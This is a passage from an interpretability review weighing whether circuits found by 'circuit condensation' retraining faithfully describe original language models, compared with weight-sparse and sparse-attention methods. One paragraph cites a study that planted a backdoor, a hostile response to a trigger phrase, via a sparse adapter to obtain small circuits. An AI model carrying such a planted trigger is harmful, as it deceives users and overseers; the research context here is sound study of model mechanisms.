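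The frozen circuit and the unmodified model have the same weights, so the rise from 0.645 to 0.735 comes from closing the other connections. The further rise to 0.930 comes with both new weights and a smaller circuit, and size could account for some of it. When Senthil Kumar cut the frozen circuit to the condensed circuit's size, it stopped working in two of three seeds. In the third it scored 0.845 on the swap, against 0.965 for the condensed circuit. (That 0.965 lies above the range of 0.910 to 0.945 given for the condensed circuit elsewhere in the paper, so the two comparisons may have used different samples.)

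The comparison does not include the adapted model with every gate open. A score near 0.93 for that model would mean that retraining had changed how it performs IOI in normal use, and a score near 0.645 would mean that the better fit exists only when the other connections are closed.

### The original model or a new one?

Retraining can preserve a network's outputs while changing how it computes them, as a small invented example shows. Components A and B both hold the input x, and the output is their average, ½A + ½B. Suppose we close B's connection, so that it carries the value from a corrupted input, and retrain the network to give its original output. Training doubles A's weight and reduces B's to zero. The retrained network agrees with the original on every input, but copying A's value from a run on 3 into a run on 1 gives 2 in the original and 3 in the retrained network. A circuit containing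 only A therefore explains all of the retrained network's output but only half of the original's.

Most of the evidence in *Circuit Condensation* comes from comparing ordinary outputs, which cannot reveal this difference. The condensed circuit chooses the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts, with a median KL divergence of 0.215. The divergence would be about the same if the original model were certain of a word and the circuit gave it a probability of 81%. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the divergence is 0.056, compared with 0.50 for the frozen circuit.

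Training minimised this same divergence, so these respectable numbers mainly show that training worked. The circuit is also closer to the adapted model with every gate open (median divergence 0.088).

The circuits can also predict the original model's errors, because the model is more likely to be wrong when a circuit scores the right answer only slightly above the alternatives. Condensed circuits predict these errors with a median AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for frozen circuits cut to the same number of connections. The condensed circuit has the higher AUROC in 10 of the 11 cases that Senthil Kumar could score, all on agreement or induction tasks.

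However, a frozen circuit cut below the size it needs is a weak baseline. At their full size, frozen circuits reach 0.981 and beat the condensed ones in all 11 cases. In four of these, the frozen "circuit" is the entire graph, which predicts its own errors perfectly by definition, but frozen circuits also do better in the other seven. The larger frozen circuit is the better choice for a researcher who mainly wants to know when the original model will fail.

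Evidence about the connections themselves is more relevant. The circuit that EAP-IG selects in the original model contains a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's connections, compared with 8% expected by chance, so condensation evidently doesn't build a route out of previously idle connections. The method itself produces some of this overlap, because the loop uses EAP-IG scores from the start, before the adapter has changed anything. In the invented network, A also mattered before retraining. The overlap suggests that the condensed circuit was part of the original mechanism, but it isn't evidence that the circuit was the whole mechanism.

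Agreement could also break down on unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified the internal representations of small transformers. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on tests of systematic generalisation, where either version sometimes succeeded when the other failed. The test prompts for condensation come from the same templates as its training prompts. Senthil Kumar reports that performance on harder IOI prompts fell in three of the four model families.

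The adapted models also changed in other ways. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, rose by a median of 9% and by as much as 74%. The 5% limit applied only to a fixed set of 320 prompts, many resembling the tasks. More than half of the combinations would have exceeded the same limit on WikiText-2.

Other work gives mixed evidence on whether retraining preserves a model's mechanisms. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) found that a circuit for tracking entities kept its function after fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that fine-tuning added and deleted many connections, mostly in the middle layers. Neither study trained a model to route a behaviour through fewer connections, an objective that directly favours a change in mechanism.

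*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related problem with transcoders, which are simplified replacements for a model's MLP blocks. In a toy model with a known circuit, transcoders could match the model's behaviour while replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones. An adapter trained to use few connections might learn similar shortcuts.

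The condensed circuit is therefore best treated as a description of the adapted model and a hypothesis about the original model. Testing that hypothesis requires running swaps on the original weights, and the only available test of this kind gave 0.645.

The problem largely disappears if fine-tuning created the behaviour, because there is no earlier mechanism for the circuit to misdescribe. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) used a sparse adapter to plant a backdoor, a hostile response to a trigger phrase, and obtained circuits up to ten times smaller than with an ordinary adapter.

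### How this differs from strict training

The training step in condensation resembles SIIT's strictness loss, but condensation doesn't prescribe an algorithm for the model to follow. The method can be used on pretrained models because it doesn't require knowing how the model performs the task, but it shows only which connections are enough, not what they compute. The swap test on IOI was possible because Wang and colleagues had already worked out an algorithm by hand.

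Condensation also swaps all the outside connections together, whereas SIIT swaps single components or random subsets, so condensation would miss two outside connections whose effects cancel. With every gate open, the adapted model may still use paths outside the circuit, since the acceptance test requires only high accuracy and low perplexity. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy to about chance on IOI and below chance on the other behaviours, so those paths usually can't do the task alone. They may still contribute, since removing random connections instead of the circuit lowered accuracy on agreement by 12 points.

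### Sparse weights and sparse attention

Training can also favour small circuits without targeting a particular behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. On 20 simple coding tasks, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models (whose weights are mostly nonzero) that predicted code equally well.

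The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has just 12 nodes, each a single neuron or channel, and 9 connections. Another circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and mislead the model, and it did. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. Successful predictions like this are better evidence that a circuit is understood than its small size.

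Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. They are also new models, so it is even less clear than with condensation how far findings about them apply to existing ones. As a preliminary answer, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark.

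A small circuit can be misleading even for the sparse model itself. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories, using zero ablation instead of mean ablation. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits. Drori also set a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and an action, and "when" after a woman's name and an action. A circuit of about 30 nodes achieved over 95% accuracy on this task, although the model had no reason to have learned the rule. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

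In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people. Drori extracted circuits using only prompts where the two people had opposite genders. When both had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits had presumably learned to pick the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori attributes the errors to the pruning method rather than to sparse training. Condensation is partly protected against this failure because it matches the original model's full output distribution, but it also searches on narrow prompts and has the extra freedom to change the weights.

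Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a pretrained model, as condensation does, and minimise the number of active attention links between token positions while keeping the loss close to its original value. Only 0.22% of the links stay active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. Circuits for particular tasks then need 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links. These ratios aren't comparable with condensation's 8.1, which is a ratio of connections between components. The method's advantage is that one retrained model serves every task.

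Draye and colleagues intend their method to reorganise the original circuits, not preserve them. On IOI and the greater-than task, only about 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same before and after retraining. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, likewise found little overlap between the connections that dense and weight-sparse transformers used to predict steps in a proof. The overlap in heads looked high or low depending on how they broke ties between heads with equal scores.

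However, low overlap does not prove that retraining changed the mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that even one fixed model can have several circuits that share few connections but all faithfully reproduce the same behaviour. Retraining may strengthen one of them until the others are no longer needed.
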